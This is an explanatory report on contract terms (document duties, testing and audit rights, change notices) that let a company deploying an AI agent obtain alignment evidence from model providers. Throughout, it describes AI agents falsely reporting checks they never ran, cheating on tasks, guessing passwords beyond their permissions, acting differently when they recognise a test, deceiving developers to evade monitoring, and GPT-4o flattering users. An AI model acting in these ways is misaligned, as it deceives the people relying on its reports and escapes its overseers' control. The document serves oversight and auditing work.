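The two sets of duties also apply from different dates. The duties on model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from that date too, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. Until then, an employer that wants the Article 13 information should require it in the contract.

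#### The EU model clauses

Public bodies in the EU can use model contractual clauses when buying AI. Procurement specialists developed them with the Commission's support, and an updated edition appeared in March 2025. The clauses come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Both are voluntary attachments to a longer contract, which must still cover price, intellectual property and liability.

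The clauses' main contribution is to give buyers information that would otherwise be prepared mainly for regulators. The Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to prepare technical documentation, including its testing procedures and test reports, chiefly so that authorities can inspect it. The full version of the clauses requires the supplier to hand over technical documentation and instructions for use as part of the delivery. Private companies are free to include the same requirement in their own contracts.

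The clauses still concern the AI system that the supplier delivers, which may run on a model someone else trained. A buyer that uses these clauses should add a separate duty for the model, preferably one that names the model's provider.

### Reports that anyone can read

Two American states require some safety disclosures by law, even where no contract does. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, these developers must publish a transparency report with the model's intended uses, restrictions and other basic facts. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of outside evaluators.

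New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring, Attorney General Letitia James announced on 17 November 2026 that a new unit would lead the act's enforcement.

The main benefit of these laws for a deployer is that the report has to be available by release day, so even a small company with no bargaining power can read it before signing. The laws also limit a provider's freedom to stop publishing, because a large developer releasing a frontier model in California has to publish something about its risk assessments.

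The assessments only have to cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition covers harm from a model evading the control of its developer or user, so the assessments can contain alignment findings. A developer might report a model's recklessness with passwords as a warning sign, for example. But an AI agent that costs an insurer $4 million in wrong payments is far below the threshold, and a developer could omit the behaviour behind those payments and still comply.

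SB 53 also lets the developer publish summaries instead of full results and redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security. The developer must describe the character of its redactions and the reasons for them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted material for five years. That rule would be useful in a private contract. If an insurer knows that the provider has withheld a result about tool use, it can ask to see the result in confidence, which it wouldn't know to do if the provider left the result out without saying so.

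### A document clause for the insurer

The home insurer could not rely on any of these duties to find out whether its agent reports checks it never made. The clause below is meant for the insurer's order form with the provider. It covers only documents, and the insurer would negotiate testing, notice and remedies separately.

> 1\. The Provider has supplied the alignment report in Schedule A for the model version named in this order form. It shall supply a new report before it moves the Customer to another version.

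A contract cannot impose duties before it exists, so the insurer has to obtain the first report during negotiations and attach it. Attaching the report also makes it part of the agreement despite any entire-agreement clause. Naming the model version stops the provider from offering one report for a whole family of models. The second sentence covers replacements, where disclosure after the event, as in the June GSA draft, would be most damaging.

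> 2\. The report covers results known to the Provider that bear on whether the model deceives users, claims to have done work it has not done, cheats on tasks, exceeds its permissions, or behaves differently when it recognises a test. It covers evidence from outputs, training, internal use and the model's internal computations. It includes results from earlier versions if a reasonable developer would consider them when assessing this one.

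The clause covers named behaviours, whereas M-26-04 focuses on bias and the state laws focus on catastrophe. "Results known to the Provider" was chosen to be broader than "the alignment assessment", because a provider may report relevant behaviour in another chapter of its system card. The provider will object that a large company cannot collect every incidental observation. It might offer to cover results known to the teams that test, train and monitor the model, and the insurer could accept that without losing much.

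The clause uses a "reasonable developer" test to stop the provider from shrinking the report by not considering earlier results. The provider could do this if the clause covered only the results it had actually considered.

> 3\. For each result, the report gives the model version and configuration, who ran the test, the method, the number of trials, the outcome, any mitigation, and important conditions that the Provider did not test.

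Without these details, the provider could satisfy the contract with a sentence of reassurance, such as that it saw no false claims in testing.

> 4\. The Provider may withhold source code, model weights, and details that would enable an attack. It may not withhold the existence, frequency or severity of a result as a trade secret. It shall list what it has withheld and why.

This clause gives the insurer the conclusion while keeping the protection the provider most needs. It avoids a general exclusion for trade secrets because that could override the rest of the clause. Its final sentence borrows from California's rule on redactions. A provider that still worries about a competitor seeing the figures can rely on the confidentiality terms.

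> 5\. The Customer may share the report in confidence with its integrator, auditors, regulators and technical advisers. It may keep a copy while it uses the model and for six years afterwards.

Standard confidentiality terms may not cover everyone on this list. Anthropic's also allow it to demand the destruction of confidential documents, which an insurer may need years later to explain why it let an agent make payments. The six-year period is not a legal standard, and the insurer should adjust it to match the time policyholders and regulators have to bring claims.

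> 6\. This clause prevails over the Provider's standard terms, service terms and policies, including later versions.

GSA's clause takes priority over conflicting commercial terms, and the insurer needs the same protection. The words "later versions" matter when a provider's service terms override the customer's agreement and can change after signing.

The integrator's contract needs a matching sentence, because the integrator is not bound by what the provider has signed:

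> The Integrator shall give the Customer any alignment information it receives from the Provider, unedited, within five business days. The Integrator shall list the instructions, filters, tools and further training it has added to the model, and state in writing if the Provider has refused a request for information.

The list of additions comes from M-26-04's request for third-party modifications. The word "unedited" keeps a sales team from replacing a result with a summary. If confidentiality terms stop the integrator from forwarding a document, the insurer can ask the provider for it directly under line 2. A written refusal is also useful, because the insurer would then know that nobody had answered its question about false reports.

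## Rights to test the model and look inside it

A testing right lets the deployer produce its own evidence, or choose someone else to produce it, whereas a document duty gives it only evidence that the provider has already produced. The home insurer can pick the claims, decide what counts as a false report, and read every failure, including kinds that the provider never looked for.

The insurer won't learn of a fault from the provider's documents if the provider overlooked it or left it out, and may miss it in testing by running too few trials or mistaking cheating for success. But the insurer can use the documents to decide what to test. For example, if the provider discloses in the alignment report that the model guesses passwords, the insurer can put a locked file in a trial claim and watch what the agent does.

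Testing also carries a legal risk. An insurer that finds its agent reporting checks it never ran, and deploys the agent anyway, will struggle to argue later that the provider misled it about that fault. The insurer should therefore decide before the test who has the authority to act on a bad result.

### Five levels of access

A test can reveal more when the tester can see more of the model. The table is ordered from least access to most.

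| What the tester can see | A question it can help answer | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs and logged actions | How often does the agent report a check it never made? | Rare faults need thousands of trials |
| Token probabilities | How likely was a false report in a run that ended well? | Covers only the wording the tester thinks of |
| Reasoning traces | Did the model write that it would skip the check? | The model can leave things out |
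| Internal activations | Did it recognise a test without writing so? | Readings need expert tools and can be wrong |
| Weights | Does retraining bring back a behaviour that seemed to be gone? | The tester needs hardware and specialists |

An API customer usually has the outputs and its own logs, which are enough to find a common fault. Token probabilities help with rarer ones. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of one), it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some APIs return these probabilities. Suppose the insurer replays a claim in which the agent skipped the exclusions check, and stops just before the final report. A false statement that the check took place might be three tokens long, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.8. Its overall probability is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004, or 1 in 250. Without the token probabilities, the insurer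 would need about 750 runs from that point to have a 95% chance of seeing the statement at least once.

The true risk is higher, because the calculation covers only one wording of the falsehood. If the model reasons before it answers, the figure applies only to the reasoning it wrote in that run. Still, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such probabilities to predict from small tests how risk would grow with up to a thousand times as many queries. An insurer that cannot review 30,000 claims therefore has good reason to ask for these probabilities.

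A reasoning trace can explain a failure that the log only records, but providers often hide traces or supply only a summary. The GSA held a public session on its draft AI clause in July 2026. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, comments there included a preference for full traces and a warning that summaries alone may give a false sense of security.

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. Anyone who holds the weights can obtain everything higher up the table and can also retrain the model. But a provider can let a tester examine activations without releasing the weights, by running the tester's analysis on its own machines and returning the results.

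Research on auditing supports asking for access to more than a model's outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need a model's internals and information about its training. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had only ordinary API access, failed. One team is a tiny sample, and because it lacked both the weights and the training data, the result does not establish which mattered more.

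In July 2026 METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. A deployer's contract could provide for similar access after an incident. A provider that refuses to share its reasoning traces with every customer might agree to share them for a single run in which the agent paid a claim it should have refused.

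### Testing the system that people use

The GSA's clause gives federal agencies a testing right at the first level. Zava explains that paragraph (j) lets the government run its own automated benchmarks on the system as users have it, and that the contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for this. According to Will, the clause lists bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" as subjects, followed by "other factors determined by the Government". Under that last phrase, an agency could test whether an AI agent guesses passwords. It would struggle to request this information under the clause's document provisions.

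The open-ended list has a drawback. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that the government should set requirements contractors can understand, and that officials could use the vague reference to ideology to exclude vendors. A private buyer can avoid this problem by naming the behaviours it will test for and keeping only the test cases secret.

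*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reported that, under the June draft, the government could test without warning and had to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as the basis for action against a contractor. Contractors objected that they could face suspension over a test they had never seen. The objection is fair, but a provider that knows the test can train its model to pass it. A reasonable compromise is for the deployer to keep its test cases private until the model fails one, and then give the provider the full transcript of that failure.

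Keeping test cases secret does not stop a model from working out that it is being tested. Commenters at the July session raised this problem too, warning that models may give evaluators the answers they expect. The insurer has an advantage over a specialist laboratory because it can mix real past claims into the agent's ordinary work, with payments blocked at the last step. This leaves fewer clues than an artificial exercise would.

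The word "automated" is also a limitation, because a benchmark that scores only the final result will count some cheating as success. A testing right should therefore cover the agent's logs and allow people to read them. The deployer should keep its test cases and scoring method on its own systems. According to Zava, OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API, which customers used to run tests, to shut down on 30 November 2026. A company that had built its test suite there would have to rebuild it.

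#### The election-information test

In the weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

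Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used its developer interface (API). This is plausible, since a consumer app adds instructions, filters and tools such as web search, and a bare API request may include none of them. However, the nonprofit also tried the web interface and says the results were comparable, so the missing safeguards may explain little of Claude's error rate.

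For a company that builds on the API, the developer-interface result may be more relevant than the app result. The home insurer's agent would lack the consumer app's safeguards unless the insurer or its integrator added equivalents, and the insurer could learn little about its own product from a good score for the app. If the integrator had added good checks, a bad score for the bare model would overstate the risk. The insurer has to test the arrangement it will run, with the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions and filters, and test again when any of these changes.

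A deployer may need the contractor's help to test a model. The final GSA clause requires contractors to provide guidance, documentation and technical capability where compliance depends on how someone configures the model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A private buyer could ask for the same, starting with a list of the safeguards that are on by default for API customers.

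### What a record of steps leaves out

The GSA clause describes its summary of an agent's steps as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the answer. A sensible explanation, even one that leads to the right conclusion, can be unfaithful.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers. The model used parallel processes, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Although the answer was correct, this explanation was wrong, and only someone looking at the internal computations could have seen how the model did the addition.

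Outputs alone can sometimes expose an unfaithful explanation. In 100 trials, GPT-3.5 preferred a woman to a man for a nursing job 74% of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender. When researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model still chose the woman 70% of the time. An insurer can run the same test on refused claims by changing only the claimant's postcode. If the decisions change and the stated reasons never mention the postcode, the reasons are unreliable.

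Explanations still have some value. A newer test measures whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and the explanations helped for every model that researchers tried. A deployer can use explanations as clues and check the important ones.

The wording of the clause matters because the June draft nearly treated the two kinds of evidence as one. According to Pullin and colleagues, that draft required the model to be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output in an auditable form. A contractor could have met the requirement with text the model wrote, and an auditor might have filed that text as proof of how the model reached its decision. Under the final wording, a vendor cannot credibly present the summary as interpretability evidence, and an agency cannot conclude that a model had acceptable reasons just because the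 summary contains no bad ones.

### Circuit-level traceability

*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) suggests that purchasing contracts require models to "demonstrate circuit-level traceability for high-stakes decisions". A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together perform an identifiable task. The model would keep a tamper-proof log linking each decision to the circuits that produced it, and an outside auditor could trace a particular output back through the computation. The insurer could then trace a refused claim to the parts of the model that caused the refusal.

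If it worked, looking inside the model would provide much better evidence than a summary of steps. An auditor could test a causal claim by switching off a circuit and checking whether the decision changes. The auditor might also find a fault before it caused a loss.

Current methods cannot explain every decision a large commercial model makes. In the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. Anthropic reported in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of a few dozen words. At three hours per claim, an insurer handling 100,000 claims a year would need more than 160 full-time analysts. Tracing only 500 disputed claims would take 1,500 hours at the same rate, but a claim file is far longer than those prompts.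 Automated analysis has probably cut the labour since then, but it does not solve the problem that the method gives no clear answer for some prompts.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties, including that important tools do not yet scale to frontier models and that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They also cite work suggesting that more than one mechanistic explanation may fit the same behaviour. This may be the most awkward problem for a contract, because if two competent auditors can trace one refusal to different circuits, a court has no obvious way to decide whether the provider has complied. A provider could also satisfy the clause with an impressive diagram that nobody can check, a danger Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater".

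The proposal is also hard to put into practice because models must be designed from the start with separable parts and built-in logging, which makes them somewhat less capable. A customer cannot add these features to a finished model, and even a large insurer is unlikely to persuade a provider to train a new one.

A narrower demand is more realistic. Anthropic has already used interpretability tools to score test transcripts from Mythos 5.2 for signs that the model recognised the test. A customer could ask the provider to apply such tools to some of the customer's own cases and report what happens when the provider suppresses the relevant pattern. The result would answer a defined question, though it would not trace a whole decision, and another team with the same access could repeat the experiment.

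### Evaluators inside the companies

Most deployers have no staff who could do this work, so they depend on outside specialists. In 2026 two large providers began giving some of these specialists regular access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them, whereas it could have vetoed the earlier review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR itself had less access for its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, when, by METR's account, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Those reviewers depended largely on knowing what to ask for, while someone with an employee's access may come across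 a problem that nobody mentioned.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company made agreements with METR, Apollo Research (known for testing models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit that builds tools for studying models) and the interpretability company Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

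Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners. The access is similar, but bank examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's access depends on Anthropic's agreement. METR can also publish its findings, while examiners' findings about American banks are normally confidential.

The evaluators give a deployer a free account of the model. They have seen more of it than any customer could, and the provider cannot completely stop them from speaking. Their account is probably the closest a small company can get to independent interpretability evidence. However, the evaluators choose their questions with the provider or according to their own priorities. They are unlikely to study how an insurer's AI agent handles flood claims, and they presumably cannot tell the insurer in private what they have agreed to keep confidential.

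Redactions and delays matter more to a buyer than to a general reader. If OpenAI asks for a critical report to be delayed by a month, an insurer may sign without knowing that the report is coming. A buyer could ask the provider to confirm before signature whether any outside report on the model is pending, and to supply each report when it is published. It could also ask the evaluator to state that no redaction conceals a finding about false reports or exceeded permissions. The evaluator could do so without revealing the confidential material.

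Providers have legitimate reasons to limit how many people have such access. METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. But a provider that sent its weights to every customer's chosen auditor would depend on the security of all those auditors, which is a good argument for having them work on the provider's own machines.

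### Audit rights in European finance

Some customers can sign a contract only if it gives them an audit right. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers, though it exempts very small insurers. Article 30 lists what their contracts must contain, with stricter terms for services that support a "critical or important function". If an insurer had handed much of its claims payment work to an AI agent, paying claims would probably count as such a function.

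For those services, the contract must give the firm, a third party it appoints, and its regulator "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". They can copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations, and the supplier must cooperate fully. Other contract terms must not limit the effective use of these rights, so a European insurer would have a strong argument against a standard clause that stopped it from hiring an outside tester.

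Unlike the embedded evaluators, a DORA auditor works for the customer and can pursue the customer's concerns. The findings go to the customer and normally stay confidential. The supplier would also find it harder to withdraw the arrangement, because without the audit right the customer's contract would no longer comply with DORA. This gives the customer unusual bargaining power, since it can truthfully say it is not allowed to accept less.

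DORA was written mainly to deal with outages, cyberattacks and suppliers that go out of business, and it does not mention alignment. An auditor could ask for records of the model's misconduct as evidence about the supplier's performance, but the supplier could reply that Article 30 does not oblige it to run new experiments or expose the model's activations. The act lets the parties agree on alternative forms of assurance if an audit would affect the rights of other clients. A supplier that serves thousands of companies from the same machines will often rely on that provision and offer a certificate or an auditor's report instead.

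Under supplementary EU rules, several firms may share an audit, but they must not rely only on certificates over time. Sharing suits AI models because customers use the same underlying model. If ten insurers split the $250,000 cost of reviewing 30,000 claim results, each would pay $25,000, though each would still need a smaller test of its own agent. DORA also requires firms to check that auditors of highly complex services have suitable skills, and an ordinary IT auditor may never have searched a model's logs for signs of cheating.

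### A testing clause for the insurer

An insurer that DORA doesn't cover can negotiate for a more modest right that deals directly with alignment. It could put the following terms in the same order form as its document clause.

> 1\. The Customer, or an adviser bound by confidentiality, may test the model and the finished agent without notice, using its own cases. Tests within the limits in Schedule B do not breach any restriction on benchmarking, security testing or reverse engineering.
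>
> 2\. The Provider shall allow these tests on the model version, settings and safeguards that the Customer uses in production. It shall not treat test requests differently from other requests.
>
> 3\. Twice a year, on request, the Provider shall run up to 200 of the Customer's cases with its interpretability tools. It shall report any signs that the model recognised a test or knew that it was exceeding its permissions, and how reliable those readings are.
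>
> 4\. If the agent makes a false report or exceeds its permissions, the Provider shall make the full reasoning trace for that run available to the Customer or to an independent expert whom both sides accept.
>
> 5\. The Customer may share its results in confidence with its integrator, auditors, regulators and other customers of the Provider.

Schedule B would set limits that protect other customers, such as a ban on attacking shared systems. The provider will want these limits, and putting them in writing also helps the insurer, because its staff then know which red-teaming they can do without risking suspension.

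The third term requires much less than circuit-level traceability. Two hundred cases are too few to find a rare fault, but they may be enough to show whether the model usually treats the insurer's test claims as real ones. If it recognises most of them as tests, the insurer should give less weight to a good result from its pilot. Providers may offer this term only to their largest customers, because it takes up specialists' time. A group of insurers could ask for one shared exercise.

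The fourth term depends on someone keeping the trace. If the insurer uses the model through a cloud platform, the provider may have no access to the run. The insurer would then have to keep the inputs and let the provider replay them, which may not reproduce a rare fault. The platform's contract should therefore cover whether the platform stores reasoning traces, for how long, and who can release them.

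The provider may resist a term that lets customers compare results. For insurers, it is one of the most valuable terms, because ten companies that each test 3,000 different claims on similar agents together have the 30,000 trials that none of them would pay for alone.

### Downloading the weights

Subject to the licence, a deployer that downloads a model's weights can look inside the model without the provider's permission. It can read the full reasoning trace, record activations, retrain the model, and hire any laboratory it likes. The provider also cannot make the deployer's test results out of date by imposing an update.

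The loss in capability from choosing an open-weight model has become fairly small. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A careful purchase can easily take that long. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. But Raschka's estimate comes from benchmark scores, and a model can be as good as another at settling claims yet much more likely to cheat.

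In Gray Swan's tests, the four models with downloadable weights cheated far more often than the best closed models. Faults that common are easy to find, and a deployer with the weights can try to train them away, but it then has to check that the training removed the behaviour rather than teaching the model to hide it. Providers of closed models do this work with large specialist teams, and their customers can at least read the results. Documentation for downloadable models is often thinner and seldom covers interpretability, so an outside laboratory might have to build its tools for a given model from scratch.

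Weights also reveal little about how the developer trained the model. The GSA's clause distinguishes an "open-weight" model, whose developer has published only the weights, from a "fully open" one, whose code and training, validation and test data are also public. The distinction affects which foreign-control rules contractors must pass on to their suppliers, but it also matters for alignment. An investigator who found a habit of guessing passwords by studying the weights could look for the exercises that rewarded it if the model were fully open, but might never learn where it came from if only the weights were available.

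The insurer may also have nobody to ask. Alston & Bird reported that contractors told the GSA they often have no contract with the publisher of an open-weight model. The insurer would also have to buy or rent suitable hardware and employ people who can run the model. If it avoids that expense by using the model through a cloud platform's API, it will usually see only the outputs, and it will lose the main advantage of choosing open weights.

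## Duties to report changes and later findings

An alignment report describes one version of a model as the provider understood it on one date. A year later, an insurer that deploys the model may still be relying on the report even though the provider has changed or replaced the model, or learned something new about it. A notice duty requires the provider to tell the customer about such events within a set time. Published terms treat these events very differently.

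| Event | Example for the insurer | Who has to give notice |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | An update makes the agent readier to believe whatever a claimant writes | OpenAI, if functionality materially falls; federal contractors, if guardrails, truthfulness or performance get materially worse |
| The provider replaces the model | The version behind the agent retires | Large providers publish retirement dates; federal contractors must also try to give access to the successor |
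| An incident occurs | An intruder copies policyholders' files | Under EU data protection law, any company processing personal data for the insurer |
| Someone makes a later finding about an unchanged model | Researchers discover that the model has been reporting checks it never made | Nobody, under the standard terms of Anthropic, OpenAI or SpaceXSI |

Mistral AI must answer a precise question about a model's limitations, but only if the customer asks. The GSA's clause for federal contracts has a similar gap. The duty to notify, as Will quotes it, applies to a "material change", so a contractor that learned its model had always guessed passwords would have no change to report. Contractors must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. But the clause requires only reasonable efforts to make the model accurate,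 and a newly discovered fault does not prove that the contractor failed to make them. Some large customers may have privately negotiated broader reporting duties.

A later finding about a model can matter as much as an update to it. An outside researcher found that Fable 5.2 cheated less when told it was in a benchmark. The model had not changed, but the finding made its good test results less reassuring. In software security, companies already routinely publish warnings about flaws in programs that have been on sale for years, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to inform affected users about vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

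European insurers covered by DORA have a partial remedy. Their contracts for critical functions must require the provider to notify them of any development that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. If the contract allows at most one false report in 10,000 claims, evidence of a higher rate is arguably such a development. If the contract sets no limit on false reports, the provider can reply that the service is running as agreed.

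### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it endorsing harmful and delusional statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

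OpenAI described the sequence of events in a postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the postmortem on 2 May.

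According to the postmortem, OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well before the release. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) and decided to go ahead. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, and it acknowledged that its release notes had too little information.

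Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) highlighted OpenAI's promise to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, as it would other safety risks. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy, let some users try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT along with their known limitations.

These were public statements of intent. In its services agreement from the same month, OpenAI promised notice only of updates that materially reduced functionality, which would not cover an update that made a model flatter its users but left its capabilities intact. To hold OpenAI to its new practice, a business customer would have needed to write it into an order form.

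The case also shows that whether a change affects a customer depends on how the customer accesses the model. An insurer whose staff asked ChatGPT for a second opinion on claims would have received unusually agreeable answers for several days. Software that used a dated version of GPT-4o through the API would have kept the old behaviour. However, OpenAI also offered an API name that pointed to whichever version ChatGPT was using, and companies that chose it had accepted such updates in advance.

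### Seven days from identification

Under the GSA clause, a contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model less truthful or capable. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it, and any negative effects found. Such a notice is more useful than a release note, but a contractor could apparently comply without giving the number of trials or the failure rate.

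The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the change. Suppose an update takes effect on 1 March and makes an agent more likely to report checks it never made. The contractor notices on 20 March and gives notice on 27 March, which meets the deadline. If the agent handles 100,000 claims a year, it has processed about 7,100 under the update by then. A contractor that finds the problem in testing might give notice before the release, but the seven-day rule does not require it to delay the update until the customer responds.

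This rule does not fit the GPT-4o case well. OpenAI identified the problem on 27 April, so a contractor in its position would have had until 4 May to tell the government. OpenAI had withdrawn the faulty version several days before then, and its two public explanations would both have met the deadline.

The delay can be longer if the contractor is a reseller, because the developer may identify the change weeks before the reseller does. A private contract should start the reporting period when either of them learns of the change, and require the developer to send its notice directly to the customer.

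#### Notice before the change

GSA's March draft required contractors to give 30 days' notice before changing which AI systems they used or adding a new company to operate them. The June draft extended this requirement to any planned material change affecting the service. Neither Will nor Zava mentions the requirement in their accounts of the final clause, which suggests, but does not prove, that GSA dropped or narrowed it.

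Software companies had objected strongly. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, argued that providers update cloud services continuously and cannot write to every contracting officer each time. It also pointed out that a 30-day wait for an urgent security fix would leave customers exposed.

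The point about security fixes is right, and a contract can let the provider install them at once and explain afterwards. But BSA also wanted "material change" to cover only harm to security, functionality customers rely on, or data handling. The GPT-4o update did not affect security or data, and a provider could argue that it left functionality intact. So a deployer should add changes in model behaviour to the definition, for example by requiring advance notice of any planned update that raises the rate of a behaviour named in the alignment report.

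### Time to test a successor

When a contractor replaces a model, the GSA clause requires it to make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the successor and its documentation alongside the old model. The overlap should last at least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava notes that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and would ask when the period starts and which endpoint (the address software sends requests to) the customer can use for testing.

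An overlap period, when both the old and new models are available, lets the customer give them the same work. Suppose the customer is an insurer whose current agent makes false reports on 1% of claims, and it wants to know whether the successor does so on 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, it needs to review about 2,300 claims from each model. At ten minutes per claim, this takes about 770 hours, which five people could manage in a 30-day overlap but would take about ten people in a 15-day one. Neither period would be long enough to detect a much rarer fault.

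Shorter notice for minor versions makes sense only if they behave much like their predecessors. Fable 5.2 is numbered as a minor update to Fable 5.1, but mentioning a benchmark changed Fable 5.2's behaviour far more than Fable 5.1's. An insurer would do better to require 30 days' notice of every replacement, or to let the provider shorten the period only if it has rerun the alignment report's tests and found similar results.

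The terms are weaker when another company controls the model's retirement. The contractor then has five business days to pass on that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide access to the successor once it becomes available. This rule will often apply, since many contractors build on someone else's model. Each intermediary that takes the full five days shortens the customer's notice by a week.

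### Retirement notices and pinned versions

According to Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. If an integrator had taken five business days to forward the notice, its customer would have had 54 days left.

Notice has been longer for other models. Anthropic gave users of Claude Opus 3 about six months' notice in 2025, and OpenAI gave developers three months before it withdrew a preview of GPT-4.5 from its API that July. AWS's policy for Bedrock in 2025 was to leave at least six months between declaring a model "legacy" and removing it. Notice in consumer products can be much shorter. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Developers could still use GPT-4o through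 the API.

A published retirement policy may not be contractually binding, and Anthropic's commercial terms do not commit the company to keeping any model version available. A deployer that needs six months to test and rebuild an agent should write six months' notice of retirement into its order form.

Until a provider retires a model, customers can usually pin it by requesting one exact version by name. For example, the full API name of Claude Sonnet 4.5 ends in its version date, 20250929. Pinning stops the provider from substituting a newer model without the customer's knowledge, and it keeps old test results relevant for longer.

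Requesting the same model does not guarantee the same quality of answers, because the provider may change its filters or the software that runs the model. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that infrastructure faults degraded Claude's responses in August and early September of that year. In the worst hour, one of these faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although customers were still requesting the same model. Notice terms should therefore cover filters, default instructions and serving software as well as the model's weights.

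Pinning also preserves a model's faults. If a provider discovers that a version guesses passwords and fixes this only in the next version, customers who pinned the old one are still using a model that does it. These customers have the most to gain from notice of later findings.

### Incident reports to governments

Providers of the most capable models increasingly have to report serious incidents, but these reports go to public authorities.

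| Law | What the provider reports | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by the model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar events | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
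| EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the Code of Practice | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |

California's deception category is the closest of these to an alignment finding. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that misleads an insurer about a policy check would not be covered. The state also exempts the reports from public-records requests. Its annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymised, so a deployer may be unable to tell whether they concern its own provider.

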